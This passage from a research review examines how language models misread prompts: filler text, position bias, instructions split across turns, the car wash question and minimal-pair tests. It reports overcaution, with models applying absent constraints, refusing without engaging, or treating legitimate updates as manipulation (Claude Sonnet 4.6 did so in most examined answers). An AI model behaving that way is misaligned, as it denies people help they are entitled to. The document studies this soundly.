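The affected questions differed from model to model. On both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA, the average correlation between two models' changes in accuracy was 0.00. Noise doesn't explain this, because each model's own changes were fairly repeatable. On MMLU-Pro, the changes measured with one half of a model's answers had an average correlation of 0.73 with those measured with the other half. Two models can still get many of the same questions wrong, but testing one won't reveal which questions the extra text makes risky for the other. Accuracy was no more likely to change on questions that other models judged ambiguous. A model's own uncertainty, measured by how often its answers varied without the extra text, was modestly correlated with the size of the change (0.21) but not with its direction.

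Most of these flips were not misreadings. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 compare right and wrong answers from GPT-5.4 on questions where accuracy changed by more than 20 points. On MMLU-Pro, 61.6 percent of the newly introduced errors were calculation mistakes, and only 6.3 percent came from answering a question other than the one asked. On SimpleQA, 96.0 percent were wrong facts. Answering the wrong question was more common on Humanity's Last Exam, at 19.4 percent.

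In one case, GPT-5.4 had to compute 22/2 + 9. Without the pseudo-words, it first chose 19, then worked through the sum and corrected itself to 20. With them, it chose 19 and then miscalculated 11 + 9 to match. In another case, the model did better with the pseudo-words. Asked which of several vowels has no vertical axis of symmetry, it correctly chose E with them, but without them it chose Z, which isn't a vowel.

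Just ten tokens of pseudo-words produced measurable instability. GPT-5.4's worst-tail degradation kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's leveled off after 100. Longer passages also affected different questions. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens correlated at 0.59 with those caused by 100, but at only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000.

Few users paste pages of random letters into a chat, so Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 with more realistic material: random web pages, random real words and word pieces, and a history of 20 other questions with the model's answers. All of these caused flips. The question history, which most resembles ordinary use, caused the most instability.

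Moving GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to low effort sharply reduced both measures and closed most of the gap with GPT-5.5. Going from medium to high effort didn't reduce worst-tail degradation further for either model. GPT-4.1 has no reasoning mode, but an instruction to think step by step cut its worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro from 19.7 to 6.4. On SimpleQA, where there is less to work out, the figure fell only from 11.8 to 7.6. The main results therefore overstate the risk for anyone who leaves reasoning on. However, the remaining errors look more like misreadings. At high effort, GPT-5.4's calculation slips largely disappeared, but it still often answered the wrong question or applied the wrong rule.

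Training that raises a model's score can make it less stable. Zhang and colleagues compared two versions of Gemma 4 12B, a small open model, on the older MMLU benchmark with 1,000 tokens of added text. The version with further training to follow instructions scored 78.5 percent, compared with 58.5 for the original, but its worst-tail degradation was also higher, at 40.7 compared with 24.5. Part of that difference may arise because the further-trained version had more right answers to lose.

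### The position of the relevant text

Surrounding text can also make a relevant passage harder to use. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), an early and influential study of long inputs, Liu, Lin and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. In a second task, also described in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024), models had to look up a value in a long list of key-value pairs. Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, highest when the relevant item was at the beginning or end and lowest when it was in the middle.

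GPT-3.5 lost more than 20 points when the document was in the middle, according to *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports a similar experiment on newer models, using 20 documents, five positions and 500 questions in each of four languages, with reasoning turned off. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, and chance could produce gaps of that size with 500 questions. The smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, had a gap of 6.8 points. Most models still did slightly better when the document was at either end than in the middle. Turning on reasoning reduced the differences between positions for the two DeepSeek models.

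Performance in English does not reliably predict performance in other languages. DeepSeek-V4's gap rose to 6.2 points in Arabic, although GPT-5.2's was only 1.2. In another test, Li and colleagues told both models to think step by step and moved the correct option in multiple-choice questions so that it was always A, then always B, and so on. GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, while DeepSeek-V4's varied by only 1.5 and 2.2.

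Li and colleagues surrounded the relevant document with random documents from the same dataset. This makes the task easier than reading real search results, because a search system returns passages that resemble the question. *UNREAL* (2026) reports that such passages lower scores more than the same number of random ones, even when the passage with the answer is always present, and that the gap grows as more are added. Models don't always do worst when the answer is in the middle. In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual test of long documents, accuracy on word and paragraph tasks was lowest there, but most models were best at restoring a missing sentence when it belonged in the middle, possibly because they relied on shared words and simple connectors.

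Position still matters a great deal when the surrounding text resembles the task. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school mathematics problem in the middle or at the end of a long input. They surrounded it with other problems and their solutions, with unsolved problems, or with unrelated prose. They tested five models and then four newer ones. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by the four newer models and by MiMo-v2-Flash, one of the first five. The inputs were about 64,000 tokens long when the surrounding problems came with solutions and about 8,000 when they did not.

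| Model | Among solved problems, at the end | Among solved problems, in the middle | Among unsolved problems, at the end | Among unsolved problems, in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96 | 8 | 98 | 22 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 | 68 | 100 | 44 |
| GLM-5.1 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 96 | 100 | 68 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94 | 96 | 98 | 78 |

Three of the four newer models had no trouble when the surrounding text consisted of solved problems, but all four lost accuracy when it consisted of unsolved ones, with losses of 16 to 56 points across the three input lengths tested. Reasoning was on for three of the models and off for GLM-5.1, and it made no obvious difference. Each figure comes from only 50 problems, so small differences mean little, though the largest losses are well beyond what chance would produce.

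When Zhang, Huang and colleagues kept the problem in the middle of the shorter inputs and added a copy at the end, accuracy returned to within four points of its level when the problem appeared only at the end, so the models could evidently solve it. In the first group of models, 76 percent of the wrong answers matched the correct answer to a surrounding problem when the target problem was in the middle, compared with 22 percent when it was at the end. Many of the models were apparently solving a neighboring problem. That would be a serious misreading of a request, but it may have more to do with picking out the right question among many than with losing track of text in the middle. Zhang, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence doesn't fully separate the two explanations. Adding up to 64,000 tokens of unrelated prose changed MiMo-v2-Flash's accuracy by no more than four points,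 so distance alone did not cause its collapse.

### Relevant text in different words

A model can often find a passage in a long document by searching for matching words. In 2025 Modarressi and colleagues introduced NoLiMa, short for "no literal matching", to remove that shortcut. They hid one relevant sentence in a long irrelevant text and wrote a question that shared almost no words with it. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which the hidden sentence is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. To answer, a model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden and recognize the connection among thousands of other words.

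Small models still do poorly on NoLiMa. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested two of them on it at several lengths, and also on a question-answering task called QA-1. Their accuracy without any added technique was as follows.

| Model and task | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% | 17.2% |
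| Qwen2.5-7B, QA-1 | 86.4% | 82.4% | 80.8% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, QA-1 | 85.2% | 80.0% | 77.0% | 75.4% |

Length affected NoLiMa much more than QA-1. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-4B had lost almost nine-tenths of its NoLiMa score but only about an eighth of its QA-1 score. Both models were already failing most NoLiMa questions at 4,000 tokens, so length is only part of the difficulty. They may also lack some of the facts the questions require, such as where the opera house is. These are small open models, so their scores are weak evidence about much larger ones.

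### Instructions spread over a conversation

In conversation, people often leave out details and add them later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested how models handle this by splitting complete instructions into pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages supply the rate, the target and the melting. The answer is five hours, but a model that overlooked the melting would get three.

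Laban and colleagues split 600 instructions into pieces. The tasks were writing Python functions, database queries, software commands and table captions, solving school mathematics problems, and summarizing sets of documents. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. They tested 15 models ten times on each instruction, in more than 200,000 conversations overall.

Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces, and the average score fell by 39 percent. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.8 to 67.9 percent on mathematics and from 93.6 to 42.3 percent on database queries. Rewording doesn't explain the loss, because the models kept 95.1 percent of their original performance on average when they received all the pieces at once as a list. The two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. They also wrote longer replies,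 which tended to contain more assumptions.

When instructions came in pieces, the models lost more consistency than ability. Laban and colleagues measured aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's scores on repeated attempts at an instruction, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16 percent, while unreliability rose by 112 percent. Good and bad attempts at the same instruction differed by about 50 points on average. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the two models tested with fewer pieces, showed the problem even when the instruction was split across only two messages.

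Models often guessed at missing details, gave a full answer too early, and then relied on that answer after the user had supplied the facts. Keeping the early answer after a later message contradicts it is a misreading, but the guess itself is not, because the missing details weren't yet in the text. To help separate the two problems, Laban and colleagues' results include conversations that ended with a message repeating every piece of the instruction. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 76.6 percent after this message, compared with 90.9 percent when it received the same pieces at once with no earlier conversation. Since the final message contained everything the model needed, the earlier exchanges, including its own wrong answers, must account for most of that gap.

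The simulated conversations are not typical of real ones. People don't usually reveal one fact at a time, and they may notice a bad guess and correct it. They may also change their minds or forget to mention something, which the simulated user never did. Laban and colleagues therefore think their figures probably understate the losses in real conversations.

Newer models have improved only slightly. When Laban's team repeated the tests on models from GPT-5 onward, the loss shrank from 39 to 33 percent, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10 to 20 percent on Python tasks. All five models in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) also did worse as instructions came in more pieces, with large losses on database queries and software commands. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found the weakness on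 questions that require several facts, and letting models search for documents didn't remove the loss. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), models lost at least 31 percent, but further training recovered 75 to 100 percent of the gap, so the weakness seems to depend heavily on training.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on threads of real questions from patients. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. This evidence is harder to interpret than Laban and colleagues' comparison of the same task in both forms, because the follow-up questions differ from the first ones and may be harder.

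A strong model can keep most of its accuracy in a long conversation. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested whether models could still use evidence from earlier in a conversation as it grew. GPT-5 kept 94.0 percent of the answers it had got right at the start, while the open models lost far more. This result doesn't show that GPT-5 can revise an answer when a new fact arrives, which is a different task from finding a fact in a long history.

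## Experiments that change one fact and should reverse the answer

A system that ignores part of a question will give the same answer however that part is worded, so a stable answer doesn't prove that it read the question. Researchers test for this with minimal pairs, which are two texts that differ only in a small detail, such as the word "not", that changes the correct answer. When Niven and Kao negated the claims in an argument test in 2019, BERT's score fell to chance. More recent experiments change an ordinary fact, such as what someone wants to carry or why they are making a trip, and check whether the model's advice changes.

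### The car wash question

In February 2026, a question spread across social media about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away to wash a car. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. When a Mastodon user asked Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, all four recommended walking, according to Jo's *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026).

The question is a good test of reading because it is easy. It requires no specialist knowledge, and the user's purpose plainly implies that the car must make the trip. But it also includes a short distance, which usually favors walking. A model that recommends walking has misread the question, because its answer fits the distance but ignores the purpose.

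In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models in February 2026 for Opper, a company that provides access to models from many developers. Each model ran at its provider's default settings and had to choose "drive" or "walk" and explain its choice. On a single try, 11 models chose "drive". In a second test of ten tries each, only five models chose "drive" every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, and 33 models were never right. The question may be harder for people than it looks, since only 71.5 percent of 10,000 people given the same two options chose "drive".

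Some of the right answers came with reasoning unrelated to the car. On the single try, Perplexity's Sonar model chose "drive" and argued that walking burns calories, and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 meters. In the ten later tries, it made the same argument but chose "walk" every time.

*The Carwash Test, Part II* (Horrocks, 2026) reran the test in May 2026 and included newer models. It asked a version of the question in consumer chat apps, once per setting. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 gave the same wrong answer, word for word. With reasoning on, every GPT model he tested except GPT-5.4 was right. Claude Opus 4.7 was right in a mode that lets the model decide how much to reason, while Qwen3.6-Plus was wrong in all three of its modes. One try per setting is weak evidence of how often a model fails. The question was also famous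 by May, and Horrocks could not rule out that Claude's training had included it.

### Distance and purpose

One famous question can't show what a model's answer depends on. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore varied the distance and measured how the answer changed. They used seven models with publicly available weights, which let them calculate the exact probability of each answer. After each question they added the word "Final:" and compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the next word. The results therefore describe the models' immediate answers, without written reasoning.

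The score, *s* = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive), is positive when "walk" is more likely and negative when "drive" is. A score of 4.9 means that "walk" is about 134 times as likely as "drive". Li and colleagues calculated the score for trips to wash the car and to get coffee, each at 14 distances from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. The sensible answer for coffee changes from "walk" to "drive" as the distance grows, but for the car wash it is "drive" at every distance.

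If the need to bring the car determined the decision, the car wash score would be negative at every distance. The table shows the scores at 10 meters and the shortest tested distance at which "drive" became more likely.

| Model | Coffee, score at 10 m | Car wash, score at 10 m | Coffee, first "drive" | Car wash, first "drive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.7 | 12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.8 | 5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
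| Qwen3-14B | 17.8 | 11.8 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.4 | 4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 6.1 | 2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.6 | 2.7 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

In every model, the car wash score fell with distance along much the same curve as the coffee score, with correlations between the two curves of 0.80 to 0.97. The purpose of the trip implies a hidden constraint, the unstated fact that the car must be there. It lowered the score by an average of 2.0 to 10.1 depending on the model, but in six of the seven models this was too little to outweigh a short distance.

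GPT-OSS-120B was right at every distance, but its score also fell as the distance grew. Its preference for walking was weak even for coffee 10 meters away, so a modest shift was enough to reach "drive". Anyone who tested it only on the car wash question would have concluded that it understood the constraint.

Li and colleagues found similar curves for driving to a gas station to fill the tank and driving to a tire shop to replace a flat tire. When they instead varied the price of a cheaper venue that couldn't provide the service, or the distance someone would have to carry a heavy purchase, most models chose correctly at every value. The curves still resembled those for the versions without a constraint, but the constraint shifted them far enough to make those choices correct.

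Any two curves that fall steadily with distance will correlate, so the high correlations are weaker evidence than the fact that none of the car wash curves was flat. The shift also varied more than Li and colleagues suggest. For Qwen3-8B, it averaged 4.9 but was 8.8 at 10 meters. A model's immediate answer can also differ from the one a user receives. GPT-OSS-20B favored walking for coffee even at 100 kilometers, which is odd for a model that can hold a sensible conversation. GPT-OSS-120B, the only model to succeed in the sweeps, was right just once in ten tries in Wunderlich's test, where it had to give its reasoning.

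### Other hidden constraints

To measure how common the problem is, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a test of 500 prompts. Its everyday questions contain a tempting cue, such as a short distance, a low price, a quick method or a business name that sounds right. In 142 of them, an unstated constraint rules out the tempting choice. Fourteen models answered each question ten times in their own words, and another model, Qwen3-32B, graded the answers. Average accuracy on the 142 questions was 84.2 percent, but it depended heavily on the kind of constraint.

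| Constraint | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An object must be at the destination | The car at the car wash | 61.5% |
| The means cannot do the job | Carrying a sofa on foot | 91.0% |
| A precondition is violated | Driving on a flat tire | 93.3% |
| The service is not on offer | Tire repair at a gas station | 83.9% |
| A step or time window is missed | The store is closed | 81.7% |

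Twelve of the 14 models did worst on questions where an object had to be at the destination. GPT-5.4 answered 60.6 percent of these correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 60.0 percent and Llama 4 Scout 29.4 percent. On 19 scenarios that came in three versions, average accuracy rose from 70.0 percent with a strong cue to 84.3 percent with a weak one, which is broadly consistent with the distance sweeps.

HOB also includes versions of its questions in which the constraint no longer applies, such as going to the car wash to pick up a gift card. Average accuracy on these was only 73.9 percent, so some models may have got the original questions right by always favoring the cautious option. HOB's results can't establish this, because most of the rewritten questions changed more than the constraint. The gift card question, for example, also mentions a friend's birthday. Li and colleagues checked 100 pairs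 of original and rewritten questions and found only four that differed little enough to count as minimal pairs.

### Scoring both versions

A better test compares the model's choices on two nearly identical questions. Let *a* be the probability that the model chooses the constrained action, such as driving, when the constraint applies, and let *r* be the probability that it chooses the same action when the constraint is removed. Selectivity is *a* − *r*. Paired accuracy, which Li and colleagues call selective balanced accuracy, is the model's average accuracy on the two versions, (*a* + (1 − *r*))/2, or equivalently (1 + selectivity)/2.

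Suppose a model always answers "drive". It gets every question right when the car has to be there, so its ordinary accuracy is 100 percent. But it also answers "drive" when the user only wants a gift card, so *a* and *r* are both 1. Its selectivity is therefore 0 and its paired accuracy is 0.5, the same as guessing. A model that always answers "walk" has the same selectivity and paired accuracy.

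Claude Opus 4.6 is a less extreme case. In the test described below, it chose the constrained action every time the constraint applied (*a* = 1.00) and 18 percent of the time when the constraint was absent (*r* = 0.18). Its selectivity was 0.82 and its paired accuracy 0.91. Its ordinary accuracy of 1.00 overstates its paired accuracy by 0.09, half the difference between its rates of applying an absent constraint (0.18) and missing a real one (zero). Ordinary accuracy overstates performance whenever a model applies absent constraints more often than it misses real ones.

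### One hundred minimal pairs

Li and colleagues then built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios, each with two versions that differ by a small edit. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" replaces an object too heavy to carry with one a person can carry easily. On average, the two versions differ in length by a quarter of a word. A language model helped draft the texts, but people decided the correct answers.

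Five people from a pool of 22 trained annotators rated each version of 141 candidate scenarios. No one saw two versions of the same scenario in the same round. Li and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least four of the five raters agreed on the action for each version and two other reviewers agreed that only the intended fact had changed. They set these rules before testing any model on the questions, except that they later relaxed the standard for natural wording.

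Ten models answered in July 2026, seven times per question, at their providers' default reasoning settings. Each had to choose between two labeled options.

| Model | Constrained action when the constraint applies | Constrained action when it does not | Selectivity | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
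| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

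All ten models applied an absent constraint more often than they missed a real one, so ordinary accuracy overstated how well each of them did. Switching from ordinary to paired accuracy also changes their ranking, moving Claude Opus 4.6 from first to fourth and DeepSeek R1 from fifth to second. The differences among the leading models are small, though, and their uncertainty ranges overlap. The gap between the leading models and GPT-5.4 or Llama 4 Scout is clearer.

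The human figures are optimistic, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because they come from the same ratings used to select the scenarios. Scenarios that raters disagreed about were usually dropped, so those disagreements didn't lower the human score. Nine of the ten models were less selective than the raters, but for three of the nine (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) the 95 percent interval includes the raters' 0.87. The test therefore doesn't show that the best models are worse than people at this task.

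When the models made errors, they tended to favor the same action in both versions of a scenario. Claude Opus 4.6 usually chose the constrained action in both versions of 19 scenarios, and there were no scenarios where it usually chose the tempting action in both. Llama 4 Scout made the first kind of error in 39 scenarios and the second in 19. Across all models, there was only one case where a model usually chose the wrong action in both versions. The harm from applying an absent constraint varies. Driving to collect a gift card does little harm, but an assistant that demands a document the rules don't require could stop someone from getting help.

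The original car wash failure also persisted in some models, but not all. Across the 16 scenarios in which an object had to be at the destination, the models chose the constrained action 73 percent of the time, compared with at least 92 percent for every other kind of constraint. When asked about walking across the street to have new tires put on a car, the average model chose "drive" only 46 percent of the time. On the 16 scenarios, GPT-5.4 was right 47 percent of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 were right 96 percent of the time, though the fame of the car wash question may have helped.

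Stating the hidden fact helped most for the models that had missed it most often. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy was 16 points higher when questions stated the fact, such as that the couch was far too heavy to carry, than when they added an irrelevant clause, such as one about the couch's fabric. The gain was 12 points for GPT-OSS-120B, 11 for Qwen3-32B and no more than 7 for the others. These three models could evidently use the fact once it was stated, so much of their difficulty was in inferring it from the text.

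### Prompts and graders that favor caution

A prompt that makes a model more cautious can seem to fix the failure if the test only includes questions that reward caution. Li and colleagues tried three added instructions on four of the models: think step by step, list the conditions that must hold, or break the goal into steps. Of the twelve combinations, only breaking the goal into steps with DeepSeek R1 produced a statistically reliable gain in selectivity, of 0.04. Listing the conditions barely changed GPT-5.4's accuracy when the constraint applied, but made the model choose the constrained action 5 points more often when the constraint did not apply.

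A fourth instruction told the models to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable. With this instruction, DeepSeek R1 applied absent constraints 31 percentage points more often, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. Its accuracy when the constraint did apply barely changed, so an ordinary test of only those cases would not have detected the problem.

On HOB, listing the conditions had looked useful. With it, the share of the 500 prompts answered correctly in all ten tries rose from 65.8 to 74.8 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 51.2 to 57.8 percent for Llama 4 Scout. Llama's gain was misleading, because its accuracy on the questions with a hidden constraint fell from 66.9 to 57.0 percent. GPT-5.4 improved both when the constraint applied and when it did not, so greater caution can't explain its gain. HOB and CORE-100 differ in their wording, answer format and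 grading, and Li and colleagues could not tell which of these was responsible for the different results. The instructions may also have had little room to help on CORE-100, where three of the four models already scored at least 0.92 when the constraint applied. A prompt's effect can also depend on the text around it. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that a prompt that made Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer the car wash question correctly in all 100 tries worked 0 to 30 percent of the time inside longer prompts.

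Automated graders can introduce the same bias. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers whose correctness they already knew. When its instructions gave only the question, the correct answer and the model's response, it graded all 480 correctly. When the instructions also described the constraint the scenario was meant to test, it marked as wrong 95 of 96 correct answers to versions with that constraint removed. A developer who used such a grader to improve a model would reward the model for applying constraints that aren't there.

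### Knowing a fact and acting on it

A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model failed to detect the decisive fact or detected it and answered anyway. Wu, Xue and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (July 2026). They wrote 1,145 requests that no one could carry out as described, such as moving water with a slotted spoon or refueling a battery-electric car at a gas station. Each request included numbers that could prompt a calculation. To pass, a model had to point out the problem and not give a plan or figure that assumed the task was possible.

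Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, with a pass rate of 54.8 percent, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5 percent. Eight models scored below 30 percent. These scores don't show how often models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues kept requests that a strong reasoning model had failed and rewrote many of those it had passed. They also included no matching requests that were possible, so a model that objected to everything would score 100 percent, just as a model that always answers "drive" does on the car wash question. For the same reason, the study doesn't show whether the three added instructions that raised scores also led models to reject sensible requests.

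Many models pointed out the problem and complied anyway. GLM-5.1 did this on 44.0 percent of the requests, GPT-5.5 on 21.7 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 on 13.5 percent. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2 percent of the time after recognizing the problem, but that figure excludes the 27.1 percent of requests where it recognized the problem and declined. They then took cases where four models had complied after pointing out the problem, and either told the model about the problem or asked about the relevant fact by itself. More than 90 percent of the new answers were correct. The models had the knowledge, though this is less surprising given that they had already mentioned the problem.

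The same separation appears when a new fact is stated outright. In *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (May 2026), Choi and Kwon tested 12 models on 351 multiple-choice dilemmas about safe behavior by AI systems, then added an update that reversed the best choice. For example, leaving a running process on a file server alone is usually safe, but if the process turns out to be encrypting the files, waiting is harmful. They counted how often a model that had been right before the update kept its old answer afterward.

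On average, models kept the outdated choice in 32.4 percent of cases, compared with 15.1 percent on two sets of ordinary commonsense questions with similar updates. Models that scored high before the update could still fail after it. On dilemmas about limited resources, Qwen3-32B was right 93.6 percent of the time before the update and kept the outdated choice in 13.7 percent of cases afterward. Llama 3.1 8B was right 96.0 percent of the time before the update but kept the outdated choice in 90.0 percent of cases. Human reviewers judged 94.3 percent of a sample valid, so some updates may not have reversed the answer cleanly, but too few to account for most of the failures.

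Choi and Kwon also examined 121 written answers in which models had kept the outdated choice. A language model classified the answers, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. Ten of the eleven models acknowledged the update every time. The exception, Llama 3.1 8B, did so in 59 percent of its answers and otherwise tended to refuse without engaging with the question. In 76 percent of all the answers, the model explicitly ruled out the required kind of action under any circumstances. Most of these failures therefore came from following a fixed rule rather than from misreading, since the model reported the new fact. Acknowledging a fact in writing doesn't prove that it influenced the decision, but it makes it unlikely that the model simply overlooked the fact.

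Claude Sonnet 4.6 also made errors because it distrusted the updates. It kept the outdated choice in 43.8 percent of cases, the second-highest rate after Llama 3.1 8B. It treated the update as invented or manipulative in 67 percent of its examined answers, compared with 3 percent for the nine other models that engaged with the updates. Choi and Kwon consider Claude's suspicion excessive, partly because it showed none on the commonsense questions, but they concede some distrust may be reasonable. An attacker can also type a false update, and a model that accepts every new fact would be easier to manipulate.

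## Comparisons with human readers

People also get some of these questions wrong. More than a quarter of the 10,000 people who answered the car wash question chose to walk, and the best models did about as well as the human raters on the minimal pairs. A model's wrong answer therefore doesn't show that it fails differently from people unless people have tried the same question under similar conditions.

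### What makes a comparison fair

People and models need to answer the same items, with the same instructions, examples and chance to reread. A language model has the whole text available while it answers, but a person who sees a sentence once before being asked about it has to rely on memory. Comparing the two is useful for learning how people follow speech or read quickly. It is less useful to an office deciding whether a model or an employee should go through a stack of letters, because the employee can reread them.

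Scoring can also favor one side. If people press a yes or no button while models write paragraphs for a researcher to grade, the researcher's judgment affects only the models' scores. The answer key can also be too strict. Suppose a text says that Anna hugged Ben, and the question is whether anyone hugged Anna. A strict key would count yes as wrong, even if a model answered yes for the same reason many people would, which is that hugs are usually mutual.

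People and models can get equal scores while missing different questions, so researchers need to compare their errors item by item. Testing an easier version of each item also helps, because it shows whether the difficulty comes from the wording under study.

### Who did what to whom

For *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024) wrote 40 questions about short statements in which named people do simple things to one another. The statements use common verbs and contain no negatives or pronouns. In one item, the statement is "Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly" and the question is whether anyone kissed Molly. The expected answer is no, because Molly did the kissing. The answer is yes for half of the questions, and half of the items mention five people instead of three.

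Seven models, none of them reasoning models, answered every question three times with no limit on length and three times with an instruction to use one word. ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Bard, Llama 2 70B, Falcon 180B and Mixtral 8x7B were tested in December 2023, and Gemini was tested in February 2024. The 400 human participants, all native speakers of English, each answered half of the questions three times, with the statement and the question on the screen together.

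Across both formats, ChatGPT-4 was right 83 percent of the time, and Llama 2 and Falcon were each right 66 percent of the time. The other four models did no better than guessing. People were right about 90 percent of the time and rarely changed their answer when a question was repeated. Falcon, the most consistent model, gave the same answer all three times for 83 percent of the questions. Some of the models' errors were also strange. Given the sentence "John read to himself, Anthony and Franck", Gemini replied that it could not determine whether anyone had read to Franck, partly because it was unclear what John was reading.

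Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models lacked a real understanding of language and made distinctly non-human errors. One of their arguments is that 51 people made no mistakes while ChatGPT-4 made some. This argument is weak because it compares one model with the best eighth of a group of 400 people, and the other 349 made mistakes too.

In *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better*, Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave the same items to 120 new people. Half saw the statement and question together, as in the original study, and were right 85.2 percent of the time. The other half saw the question only after the statement had disappeared, and were right 73.0 percent. The puzzles are evidently harder for people than the original study suggested.

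It isn't clear why even the people who could reread did worse than the original 400. Rakshit and colleagues point to two very easy attention checks, which they say the original analysis counted as questions. Dentella and colleagues say they left these out. Even if they were counted, the checks could not explain the gap, because adding one question in 20 that everyone answers correctly raises an accuracy of 89.5 percent only to 90 percent. Practice may have contributed, since the original participants saw every question three times.

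Some of the human errors came from reasonable inferences. Two-fifths of the questions were about kissing, hugging or greeting, which people usually do to each other. These questions drew more unexpected answers than the others from people, in both of the new groups and in the original data, and from Bard and Gemini, the weakest models. The text doesn't clearly contradict such answers, because none of the statements contains a negative and an expected answer of "no" only means that the text doesn't mention the action.

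The original grading of the models' longer answers was also unreliable. One item says that Molly laughed at Andrew and asks whether anyone laughed at him. Falcon correctly replied that Molly had, but the graders marked this wrong. Rakshit and colleagues recruited 350 people to judge all 840 of the longer answers, and changed a grade only when at least 80 percent of the people judging that answer disagreed with the grade. They changed 191 grades from wrong to right and 54 from right to wrong, which would raise the models' average accuracy on longer answers by 16 percentage points.

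The new grades are not a reliable answer key either. The judges came from the same recruitment site as the people who had missed 15 to 27 percent of the puzzles. Someone who assumes that a kiss was returned will approve an answer that assumes it too. On more than a third of the answers, the judges did not reach 80 percent agreement either way.

The results for newer models don't depend on this regrading. In December 2025 Rakshit and colleagues ran the puzzles three times on two reasoning models, o1-mini and GPT-5, and both had perfect scores. Among the 2023 models, GPT-4 and Falcon beat the people who could not reread, but none beat the people who could. Rakshit and colleagues consider the version without rereading more natural, because people seldom reread a sentence they have understood. For work with documents, however, the version with rereading is the better guide.

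Llama 2's results also depended on the scoring method. It assigned a higher probability to the expected answer than to the unexpected one on every item, although its written answers were often wrong. The model evidently had information that its replies didn't reflect, but this is little help to a user, who sees only the replies.

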